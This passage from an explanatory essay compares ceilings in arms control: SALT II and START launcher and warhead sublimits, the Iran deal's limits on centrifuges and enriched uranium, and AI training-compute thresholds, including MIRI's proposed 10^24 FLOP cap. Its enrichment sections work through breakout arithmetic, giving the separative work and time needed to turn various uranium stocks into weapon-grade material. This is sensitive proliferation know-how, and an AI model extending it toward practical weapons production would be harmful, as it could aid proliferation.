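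This left each side free to mix. The Soviet Union could have put all 1,320 MIRVed missiles in silos, where they would have posed the greatest threat to American silos. The formula also didn't settle how to count bombers with long-range cruise missiles, which the United States was developing. The SALT II treaty of 1979, in the text at The American Presidency Project, dealt with both problems by adding more ceilings inside the total:

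- 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1981.
- Within that total, 1,320 launchers of MIRVed missiles and bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles.
- Within the 1,320, 1,200 launchers of MIRVed missiles.
- Within the 1,200, 820 launchers of MIRVed land-based missiles.

Ballistic missiles carried by aircraft also counted, but a separate protocol banned their deployment until the end of 1981. Each party could choose its own mix within each ceiling.

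Suppose a country has 700 MIRVed land missiles, 450 MIRVed submarine missiles, 100 cruise-missile bombers and 950 other launchers and bombers. It wants as many MIRVed land missiles as possible. The treaty bars new silos, so the country has to convert silos that hold single-warhead missiles.

| Ceiling | Limit | At the start | After 50 conversions | After 70 more, with 70 submarine tubes retired |
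|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRVed land missiles | 820 | 700 | 750 | 820 |
| All MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,150 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers | 1,320 | 1,250 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| All launchers and bombers | 2,250 | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,130 |

The country reaches the limit of 1,200 first, after 50 conversions, when the land-missile ceiling still has room for 70 more. To convert more, it has to retire a MIRVed submarine missile for each new MIRVed land missile. After 70 such trades it reaches the land-missile ceiling of 820 and has to stop.

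In the other direction, the country can always replace a MIRVed land missile with one on a submarine. The land total falls by one and the other three stay the same. It can also replace a MIRVed submarine missile with a cruise-missile bomber, which lowers the count under the 1,200 ceiling by one and leaves the count under the 1,320 ceiling unchanged. The reverse trades are legal only while the count is below the inner ceiling. The nested limits therefore favored submarine missiles and bombers, which were less suited to a surprise attack on silos because submarine warheads were less accurate and bombers were slow.

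But these ceilings counted launchers, and the weapons they favored could carry more warheads. SALT II allowed at most 10 warheads on a land missile, 14 on a submarine missile, and an average of 28 long-range cruise missiles on each bomber equipped for them. A country that replaced 100 land missiles carrying 10 warheads each with 100 submarine missiles carrying 14 each would gain 400 warheads without raising any count. A drafter worried about a first strike might accept this, but one who wanted smaller arsenals would not.

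When they signed, the two governments also recorded their holdings. The United States had 2,283 launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union had 2,504, so the 2,250 limit required cuts of 33 and 254. The inner limits required no cuts and only restricted what each side could build later, which probably made them easier to accept. The Soviet Union had 608 MIRVed land missiles and the United States had 550, both well under the limit of 820.

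### The argument over 3,300 warheads

By 1987 the two sides had agreed on a ceiling of 6,000 warheads and were discussing sublimits for ballistic missiles. The State Department memorandum of 9 December records that the Americans wanted at most 4,800 warheads on these missiles and the Soviets 5,100. The draft also limited land-based and submarine warheads to 3,300 each. Paul Nitze asked the Soviets to delete the submarine limit "so that there would be freedom to mix", but he wanted to keep the land-based one.

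Marshal Akhromeyev suggested deleting the limit of 3,300 land-based warheads. He said the Soviet Union would not exceed it anyway, and that he was objecting over the two sides' rights. He asked why Moscow should accept a sublimit on its main force if Washington would not accept one on submarines. Nitze replied that the rule was equal because it would bind the United States too. Ronald Lehman added that a limit the Soviets never meant to exceed should cause them no difficulty, and that sublimits had precedents in SALT. Akhromeyev still considered the formally equal rule a Soviet concession because the two countries' forces were structured differently.

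*Negotiating Primacy* gives American estimates for 1980 that can be used to test his claim. The test assumes that each side fills a ceiling of 4,800 missile warheads and keeps its 1980 division between land and sea.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based warheads | about 3,790 | about 1,560 |
| Submarine warheads | about 1,010 | about 3,240 |
| Effect of a 3,300 limit on land | Must move or give up about 490 | None, with about 1,740 to spare |
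| Effect of a 3,300 limit at sea | None, with about 2,290 to spare | None, with about 60 to spare |

On these figures Akhromeyev was right. The land limit would have restricted only the Soviet force. The submarine limit would not have forced an American cut, but it would have left the United States almost no room to move more warheads to sea. Lehman's argument therefore applied equally to his own side, since Washington too could have accepted a limit it didn't expect to exceed. Nitze told Akhromeyev that the treaty would require many changes in American forces, which was true of the treaty as a whole but didn't answer the point about this limit.

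START I, signed in 1991, has no general sublimit on land-based warheads. A summary from Parliamentarians for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, an international network of legislators, lists the warhead limits that the parties did accept:

| What counts | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| All warheads, under the counting rules | 6,000 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 |
| Warheads on heavy land-based missiles (154 missiles) | 1,540 |
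| Warheads on mobile land-based missiles | 1,100 |

The limits of 1,540 and 1,100 warheads are separate sublimits within the 4,900 limit. A party that filled both would have 2,260 missile warheads left for submarines and lighter missiles in silos. A party that used all 4,900 could reach 6,000 only with another 1,100 warheads attributed to bombers, for example 110 American cruise-missile bombers counted at ten each.

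The United States had no heavy or mobile land-based missiles in service, so both inner limits constrained only Soviet forces. In a side letter, Moscow promised to eliminate 22 launchers for its heavy SS-18 missile every year for seven years, or 154 in all. Akhromeyev had blocked the general sublimit on land-based warheads, but the Americans got limits on the missiles that worried them most.

### When steering is worth the trouble

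Sublimits work best when drafters know which weapons they want fewer of. Halving the heavy missiles made a first strike less attractive to both sides. The mobile sublimit is harder to defend on those grounds, because mobile missiles are hard to destroy in a first strike. The Americans worried that they were also hard to count. The limit was meant to make cheating less rewarding, but it also discouraged one of the safer ways to base a missile.

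Henry Kissinger warned that sublimits could push a country toward the wrong kind of force. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, he criticized President Reagan's 1982 proposal, which would have limited sea-based warheads to between 2,500 and 3,000. He calculated that this would cut the American submarine fleet from 42 boats to 15 or fewer, with at most ten at sea at once instead of 25 to 30. The estimate of 15 boats is plausible, since 15 submarines with 24 missiles each and eight warheads per missile would carry 2,880 warheads. If an enemy learned to find submarines, it would then have far fewer to hunt.

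Each extra category also needs a boundary that both sides can check. For example, SALT II's ceilings on bombers required the Soviet Union to alter 31 Myasishchev tankers so that observers could see they could not serve as heavy bombers. Within weeks of signing the London treaty in 1930, the American government wrote to Tokyo and London to confirm that a navy could replace an old light cruiser only with another light cruiser, because the word "category" in the treaty had left that unclear. A single total avoids such disputes, though it still needs a definition of what it counts.

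How freely a party can safely choose its mix of weapons under a ceiling depends on how much the counted items differ. Kissinger suggested replacing both arsenals with as few as 500 single-warhead missiles each and letting each side choose between silos and mobile launchers. The launcher and warhead counts would be the same, so neither side could raise its warhead total by changing its mix. Warships differed much more. Under a single tonnage ceiling, France could have chosen between submarines and cruisers, which posed very different dangers to Britain, so British resistance to a single ceiling was reasonable even if the category system suited Britain.

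New START returned to freedom to mix in 2010, with no sublimit on heavy, mobile or land-based missiles. Its negotiators were short of time, and each sublimit would have reopened the argument that Akhromeyev and Nitze had in 1987. The drawback was that Russia could again put as many of its permitted warheads as it liked on heavy missiles in silos.

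## Capping the capacity to enrich uranium in the Iran deal

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 also set several ceilings, but none of them covered a weapon. Iran had no nuclear weapons and said it wanted none. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union wanted to limit how quickly it could make the explosive for one. So the deal capped the machines Iran used to enrich uranium, its stock of enriched uranium, and the level to which it could enrich. A cap on AI chips would similarly limit the means of production.

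### Centrifuges and separative work

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapon designers want about 90 percent.

To raise the share of uranium-235, a plant combines uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which turns into a gas when heated. It feeds the gas into a centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins very fast. The heavier molecules collect near the wall, so the gas near the middle contains slightly more uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, where each stage passes its enriched gas to the next.

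Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, gives the formula:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

F is the weight of uranium fed in, P the weight of enriched product and W the weight of waste, which engineers call tails. The lowercase letters are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The function V assigns a value to a kilogram of uranium at a given concentration, so the formula gives the value the plant has added. The physicist Paul Dirac introduced the idea in 1941. The advantage of measuring in SWU is that a given machine does roughly the same number a year whatever the concentration of the gas inside it.

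Bernstein, a physicist, could not follow one step in the standard derivation. That step divides the change in entropy by the share of molecule pairs that are unlike, although a centrifuge acts on single molecules. He also warns that the function gives only the minimum work, and that real machines need far more energy.

A common rule of thumb is that one bomb takes 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235. To make that much, a plant that leaves 0.3 percent in the tails needs 5,456 kg of natural uranium and discards 5,431 kg. With values of 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, the formula gives about 4,820 separative work units (SWU).

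A plant can enrich uranium faster by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails, because this takes less separative work. *Another Dirac* (2010) notes that this may be worthwhile when hexafluoride is plentiful. With 0.4 percent uranium-235 in the tails, producing the same 25 kg takes about 4,260 SWU, 12 percent less, but needs 7,200 kg of natural uranium.

### How long to one bomb's worth

Breakout time here means the time Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on the number of centrifuges, the output of each, and the amount and enrichment level of the uranium Iran already has.

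Iran's oldest and most common centrifuge is the IR-1. *Another Dirac* puts the theoretical limit for Iran's machines at about five SWU a year each and their actual output at no more than half that. King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) gives about one for the IR-1. The table uses 0.9 for the IR-1 and a rough estimate of 5 for the newer IR-6.

| Machines | SWU a year | Starting from natural uranium | Starting with 300 kg of 3.67 percent hexafluoride | Starting with 1,000 kg of it |
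|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1 | 4,554 | 12.7 months | 10.2 months | 4.5 months |
| 19,000 IR-1 | 17,100 | 3.4 months | 2.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 5,060 IR-6 | 25,300 | 2.3 months | 1.8 months | 0.8 months |

The first row shows what the 2015 deal allowed, and the second shows roughly what Iran had installed before it. Neither limit would have been enough alone. Cutting the centrifuges from 19,000 to 5,060 adds about seven and a half months with a 300 kg stock, and holding the stock to 300 kg instead of 1,000 adds almost six months with 5,060 IR-1s.

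Fluorine makes up about a third of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so 300 kg of hexafluoride contains only 203 kg of uranium. That is too little to make one bomb, so the plant has to make up the difference from natural uranium. With 1,000 kg of hexafluoride, the plant can make all 25 kg needed for a bomb from the stock.

Stocks of enriched uranium save so much time because most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 percent enrichment there are about 26, so the plant has removed more than 110 of the 140. The next table shows how much work remains to produce 25 kg of 90 percent uranium, again with 0.3 percent in the tails.

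| Starting material | Uranium needed | SWU left to do | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7 percent | 5,456 kg | 4,820 | 12.7 months |
| 3.67 percent | 665 kg | 1,725 | 4.5 months |
| 20 percent | 114 kg | 460 | 37 days |
| 60 percent | 38 kg | 113 | 9 days |

At the assumed output, these times are minimums, because they leave out delays such as rearranging the cascades and filling them with gas.

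### The argument over 190,000 SWU

Negotiators dealt with Iran's stock of enriched uranium before its centrifuges. In the interim deal of November 2013, printed in the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5 percent for six months, to dilute half of its 20 percent uranium, and to keep the other half as oxide for reactor fuel. The 20 percent material had already received about nine tenths of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, so diluting or converting it was the quickest way to lengthen the breakout time.

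The longer-term argument was about capacity. On 7 July 2014 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that the West wanted Iran to accept 10,000 SWU, while his officials said the country needed 190,000. The Iran Primer's *Latest on Nuke Talks* (2014) quotes him as saying that Iran might not need this capacity for another two or five years, but that it was "our absolute need".

Press reports sometimes converted the figure into a number of centrifuges. Lincoln Daily News took it to mean 190,000, which was 19 times as many as Iran was operating. That is correct only if every machine is an IR-1. On the estimate used here, 38,000 IR-6s would provide the same capacity. Iran had also installed about 9,000 more IR-1s but had never run them, and Inter Press Service's *Khamenei Remarks Show Both Sides Maneuvre on Enrichment* suggested that Iran meant them as bargaining chips.

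Iran argued that it needed to enrich uranium to fuel its power reactor at Bushehr. According to The Iran Primer, a quasi-official Iranian website said the country would need industrial-scale enrichment once its Russian fuel contract ended in 2021. Inter Press Service cites Princeton specialists who put Bushehr's needs at about 100,000 SWU, roughly half of Khamenei's figure. Western officials replied that Iran could buy better and cheaper fuel from Russia.

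Even the Princeton figure was more than the other side could accept. A plant that does 100,000 SWU a year could turn natural uranium into enough material for one bomb in less than three weeks, and a plant that does 190,000 SWU could do it in nine days. A country that can fuel one large reactor therefore has about twenty times the capacity it needs to make a bomb in a year, so no ceiling on capacity can let it fuel the reactor and still keep it from making a bomb in that time.

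The Obama administration wanted a breakout time of at least a year and estimated that Iran's was two to three months. That estimate is consistent with a calculation that about 10,000 working IR-1s with a ton of 3.67 percent hexafluoride would need 2.3 months. The one-year goal shifted the argument from Iran's energy needs to how much warning other governments needed. It also meant negotiators could let Iran keep more centrifuges if it kept less enriched uranium.

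### The limits of 2015

The deal's technical limits are in the European External Action Service's *Annex I*. The periods they cover began on 16 January 2016, when the deal took effect.

| What the deal covered | Limit | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Machines enriching uranium at Natanz, the main plant | 5,060 IR-1s, in at most 30 cascades | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock | 300 kg of hexafluoride at up to 3.67 percent, or the equivalent in other chemical forms | 15 years |
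| Fordow, a plant under a mountain | 1,044 IR-1s and no uranium | 15 years |
| Research using uranium | Only the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, in small numbers | 10 years |
| Rotor tubes and bellows, the key centrifuge parts | No number, but inspectors verify every one | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | No number, but inspectors monitor all of it | 25 years |

Although the two sides had argued in separative work units, the annex defines Iran's "enrichment capacity" as a number of centrifuges of one type. Inspectors can count centrifuges, but output depends on their speed, the flow of gas and how often they break down. Naming the type accounted for differences in quality, as a quality score would have done for tanks. If the deal had allowed 5,060 centrifuges of any type, Iran could have replaced its IR-1s with IR-6s and raised its capacity more than fivefold.

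A ceiling of 4,554 SWU would have prevented that, but the parties would have had to agree on the output of every centrifuge model. It would also have let Iran do the same work with about 900 IR-6s, which fit into a much smaller building.

The deal let Iran store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. Iran removed more than 13,000, two thirds of its total, along with 98 percent of its uranium stock, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The centrifuges went into a hall at Natanz under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors. Iran could use them only to replace broken ones, one for one, and could build new IR-1 centrifuges only when the spares fell to 500 or fewer.

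Iran put the spare machines in storage, as the superpowers did with the warheads they took off their missiles, and reinstalling the machines would have at least tripled its capacity. But Iran also had to remove pipes, valves and power equipment, so it could not have reinstalled them quickly or without the inspectors noticing.

Under the stock limit, Iran had to keep diluting any enriched uranium above 300 kg or selling it abroad in return for natural uranium. Fuel assemblies from Russia for Russian-supplied reactors did not count, because turning finished fuel back into gas is slow and hard to hide.

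The research rules limited what Iran could learn as well as what it could make. Iran could test IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges in small cascades, but tests of up to 30 machines could begin only eight and a half years into the deal. After each run with either type, it had to mix the enriched and depleted gas back together so that no enriched uranium accumulated. From the end of year eight, it could build up to 200 centrifuges of each type a year, but without rotors until after year ten.

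### Criticisms and replies

The Bipartisan Policy Center objected that this schedule would give Iran a "surge capacity" of advanced machines as soon as the first limits ended. Two years of production would yield 400 IR-6s, which could produce about 2,000 SWU a year once they had rotors. If Iran ran them alongside its 5,060 IR-1s, with the stock still at 300 kg, its breakout time would fall from 10.2 months to about 7. The IR-8s would shorten it further.

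In the deal's favor, the stock and enrichment limits lasted five years longer than the machine limit, and the monitoring of parts and ore lasted longer still. But the stock limit loses much of its value as the machines improve. In the first table, with 5,060 IR-6s, it lengthens breakout time only from about three weeks to less than two months. The critics were right that breakout time would shrink sharply after year ten. A stronger defense of the deal was that Iran was only two to three months from a bomb's worth of enriched uranium in 2014, so even a temporary limit gave years in which it was further away. Whether those years justified what was given up in exchange depended on what one expected Iran and the other governments to do with them.

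Breakout time is also a weak summary of the danger. It covers only the time needed to enrich the uranium, and Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon. The estimate also varies with its assumptions. If a skilled designer needs only 15 kg, 5,060 IR-1s with 300 kg of stock could produce it in about five months, instead of the ten needed for 25 kg. If the machines average 0.75 SWU instead of 0.9, the time for 25 kg rises from 10.2 months to 12.3. Official estimates of a year probably assumed a similarly low output or allowed time for rearranging the cascades.

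Above all, breakout time covers only the plants that inspectors visit, and a government that wanted a bomb might prefer a secret one. The deal addressed this risk separately, by letting inspectors track uranium from the mine and centrifuge rotors from the workshop. Inspectors could also ask to visit undeclared sites, and a dispute over access could take up to 24 days to resolve. Given these rules, breakout time was a reasonable way to compare packages of limits on the declared plants, as long as nobody took it for a forecast.

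### How Iran passed each limit

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it then abandoned its commitments step by step from May 2019, and stopped implementing them altogether on 23 February 2021. It broke the main limits in this order:

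- July 2019: the stock passed 300 kg, and a week later Iran enriched above 3.67 percent, to about 4.5.
- September 2019: it dropped the limits on research.
- November 2019: it resumed enrichment at Fordow.
- January 2020: it declared that it would accept no limit on the number of machines, and late that year it began enriching with IR-2ms in the main hall at Natanz.
- January 2021: it enriched to 20 percent, and in April to 60 percent.

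Iran could have undone most of these steps by shipping out uranium or switching off machines, but its engineers would have kept what they learned from the research about running cascades of advanced centrifuges. In June 2022 Iran also removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. The inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran was making, and the IAEA says it will never be able to restore that knowledge.

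By October 2024 Iran's stock of enriched uranium was 6,604 kg, more than 32 times the limit, according to The News' *Iran moves to stop increasing enriched uranium stockpile*. The limit used here is 203 kg because the IAEA weighs only the uranium. The IAEA estimated that the stock had reached 9,875 kg by 13 June 2025, nearly 49 times the limit. By then Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed in three plants.

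The most dangerous part of that stock was also among the smallest, 441 kg at 60 percent. If a plant enriches it to 90 percent and leaves the tails at 20 percent, since it has no need to extract more, each 25 kg of 90 percent uranium takes 44 kg of the stock and only 56 SWU. The stock is enough for ten bombs. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has given the same number.

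All ten would need about 560 SWU. The 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges allowed by the 2015 deal could do that in six or seven weeks, so by 2025 restoring only the old limit on machines would have achieved almost nothing.

### A stock that inspectors cannot find

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear plants on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but the United Nations restored its sanctions later that month, and Iran declared the agreement void in November.

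The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and intense fighting lasted until April. The IAEA reported on 4 June, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that its inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station since those attacks. It could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stock, or the number of centrifuges. In September its board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

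The next report, of 13 November 2026, changed little. The inspectors still could not account for the 441 kg of 60 percent uranium or for another 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). These figures date from June 2025, because nobody has measured the stock since. The IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, but did not find that it had.

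Some evidence suggests that Iran has not resumed large-scale enrichment. Its officials have said that enrichment stopped because of the damage, and Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of attempts to repair the bombed sites. In June, he said most people believed the 60 percent uranium was still near Isfahan, where Iran stored some of it in tunnels. But satellite images from earlier in the year showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance, and they cannot show what the vehicles carried.

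Iran has a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which it declared the day before the first attack. The IAEA had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it holds any nuclear material.

The plant could be small. Before the attacks, Iran ran IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow in cascades of 174. By the estimate used here, one such cascade does about 870 SWU a year, enough to make a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from 60 percent uranium in three and a half weeks, if Iran still has the uranium and the machines. A new ceiling on centrifuges would have to be close to zero to prevent this, and inspectors could not verify it without knowing where the machines are. Removing or diluting the 60 percent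 uranium would lengthen the breakout time far more than any plausible cut in machines, so a new agreement would have to start with that uranium.

Neither the United States nor Iran seems close to a deal. Trump suggested on 12 November that he did not need one. At that month's IAEA board meeting, Iran, Russia and China said that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no country can suspend its inspection agreement on its own.

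## Capping AI by the operations used in training

In the Iran talks, both sides could calculate how much enrichment it takes to get from natural uranium to a bomb. Lawmakers writing AI rules have a similar measure of effort in training compute, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. But nobody has a formula for how many FLOP make a model dangerous.

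### Two ways to count

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed it text in fragments called tokens, compare its predictions with the real text, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a threshold measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two formulas for counting them. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

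The hardware formula multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed in FLOP per second, and the share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. The Commission assumes that the chips achieved half their peak speed:

370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

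The other formula, which needs no information about chips, puts training compute for most large language models at about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used in training. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction for each token, and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

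A developer can use either formula, but a foreign inspector would probably rely on the chip-based one, because a developer can misreport tokens more easily than it can hide a building full of hardware. An inspector who knows how many chips ran, and for how long, can assume they ran at full speed and calculate the most operations they could have performed. If the chips averaged half that speed, the inspector's figure is twice the real one.

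The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 percent. This margin is wider than the roughly 20 percent of extra weight that a navy could explain away on a battleship, but it matters less for AI because developers compare training runs that differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

### What belongs to a model's total

The formulas are simple, but someone still has to decide which computation to count, because developers do much more than run one large training job. After pre-training, the first stage, they fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. They also train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, and use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

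The Commission's rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The table applies the rule to an invented model.

| Work | FLOP (× 10²⁴) | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, nine tenths of it discarded | 1 | Yes, including the discarded part |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | 0.5 | Yes |
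| An earlier training run that failed | 5 | No, if the developer kept only the lessons |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | 20 | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | 0.3 | No |
| Safety tests | 0.2 | No |
| Total spent | 35 | |
| Total counted | 9.5 | |

The developer used 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but less than 10²⁵, the Act's threshold, counts toward its model. The guidelines do not explicitly mention failed training runs, but they exclude work that helps only through what people learned from it, and a run whose parameters the developer discarded fits that description.

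Excluding failed runs and safety tests is sensible, because a failed run leaves nothing in the finished model and counting safety tests would penalize developers for doing more of them. The treatment of distillation is harder to defend, because the small model inherits much of the ability that the large one needed many operations to acquire. The operations used to generate synthetic data are also exempt if the data is publicly accessible, so a developer just over the limit could publish its data and drop below it. That would probably be unattractive, because competitors would get the data too.

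Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by stopping a run just below it, saving the parameters and starting a "new" run from them. The compute used to produce the saved parameters counts toward any model that starts from them, and everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run counts as development of the same model.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company could add almost 10²⁵ FLOP without those duties. If the company cannot know the original figure for one of the most capable models, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August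 deadline*.

American lawmakers have differed on which models derived from large ones to cover. The 2024 California bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to fine-tune a covered model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from the largest ones, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes. The state later removed that clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

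### Thresholds that trigger duties

| Law | Threshold | Applies from | What a developer above it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | August 2025 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | Publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | January 2027 | Similar duties |

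A developer can train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP under all three laws if it meets their duties, so none of these numbers is a ceiling. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These powers do not limit the size of a training run.

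California counts the operations used in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as well as in the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It also counts integer operations, so a developer can't escape the law by training with whole-number arithmetic. New York copied most of these rules. In both states, the full set of duties applies only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

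In the EU, a developer has to estimate the total operations used to train a model before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can then argue that its model is less capable than expected for that total, for example by submitting test results. It can't argue that its safety measures have removed the risk, because the Commission treats those measures as part of the duties that apply above the threshold. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold if it judges that model to be as capable as the most advanced ones.

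The threshold therefore works as a filter. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor in 2025, recommends using compute as an easy first check to decide which models deserve closer attention. This filter could miss some dangerous models. In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), the state's legislature warned that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

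Misclassifying a model matters much less when the threshold is a filter than when it is a ceiling. If a harmless model crosses 10²⁵ operations, its developer writes some reports and perhaps wins an exemption. If a dangerous model stays below the threshold, the Commission can still act. A ceiling would ban the harmless model and permit the dangerous one, which would already exist by the time anyone noticed the mistake.

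### MIRI's proposed ceiling

The most detailed proposal for an actual ceiling comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. By superintelligence they mean AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would work as follows:

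- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ must declare it, get approval and accept monitoring. The governing body may pause the run.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- People may keep using models that already exist, including larger ones, but may not spend more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of them.

The agreement would allow exceptions for purposes such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars. It would also restrict research into better training methods, since these could make a legal run more dangerous. Inspectors would check that the monitored runs use only approved methods.

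MIRI explains its thresholds in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It would rather limit what models can do, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training, when a dangerous system might already be impossible to contain. FLOP can be estimated before training, and inspectors can check them by monitoring the chips.

The team does not claim to know how high a limit would be too high, and writes, "Unfortunately, nobody knows." Scaling laws predict how much a model's errors in guessing text will fall as its training compute grows, but researchers can't tell from a lower error rate whether the model can design a weapon or do AI research by itself. The predictions also apply only if training methods and data stay the same, and both have been improving fast.

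MIRI therefore calls its limits a gamble. It is betting that nobody could build superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the methods available when the agreement begins, and that secret research after that date would not make 10²² FLOP enough. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

### Are the limits too low?

The obvious objection is that the ceiling would have banned the training of models that MIRI considers safe enough to keep using. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI said in 2025 that the most advanced models were not yet dangerous in the sense it cared about, but it set its ceiling far below the compute used to train them. A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars, which many companies and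 some universities could afford, so the agreement would restrict all of them. MIRI acknowledges that a limit set too low would lose a great deal of value.

MIRI answers in part that the limit would be less severe by the time it took effect, which the team expects to be in one or two years. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. On that estimate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would then match a 2025 run of 3 to 9 × 10²⁴, about the size of the DeepSeek and OpenAI models. Because of the exception for existing models, people would also keep what they have, though they would lose future improvements.

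A low ceiling is also harder to enforce. MIRI admits that 100,000 chips doing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips doing one of 10²⁴. Its plan bans clusters of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴. At that rate they would reach 10²² in about a week and 10²³ in 73 days. A cluster within the chip limit could therefore carry out a run that legally needs approval, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find a cluster that small.

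Whether a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is too low depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. People who share MIRI's view that a mistake could end human civilization will accept a large loss of useful AI to avoid it, while those who consider that very unlikely will see the limit as a ban on ordinary commercial products. Technical work on FLOP cannot settle this disagreement, but evidence about how much training compute produces dangerous abilities would narrow it.

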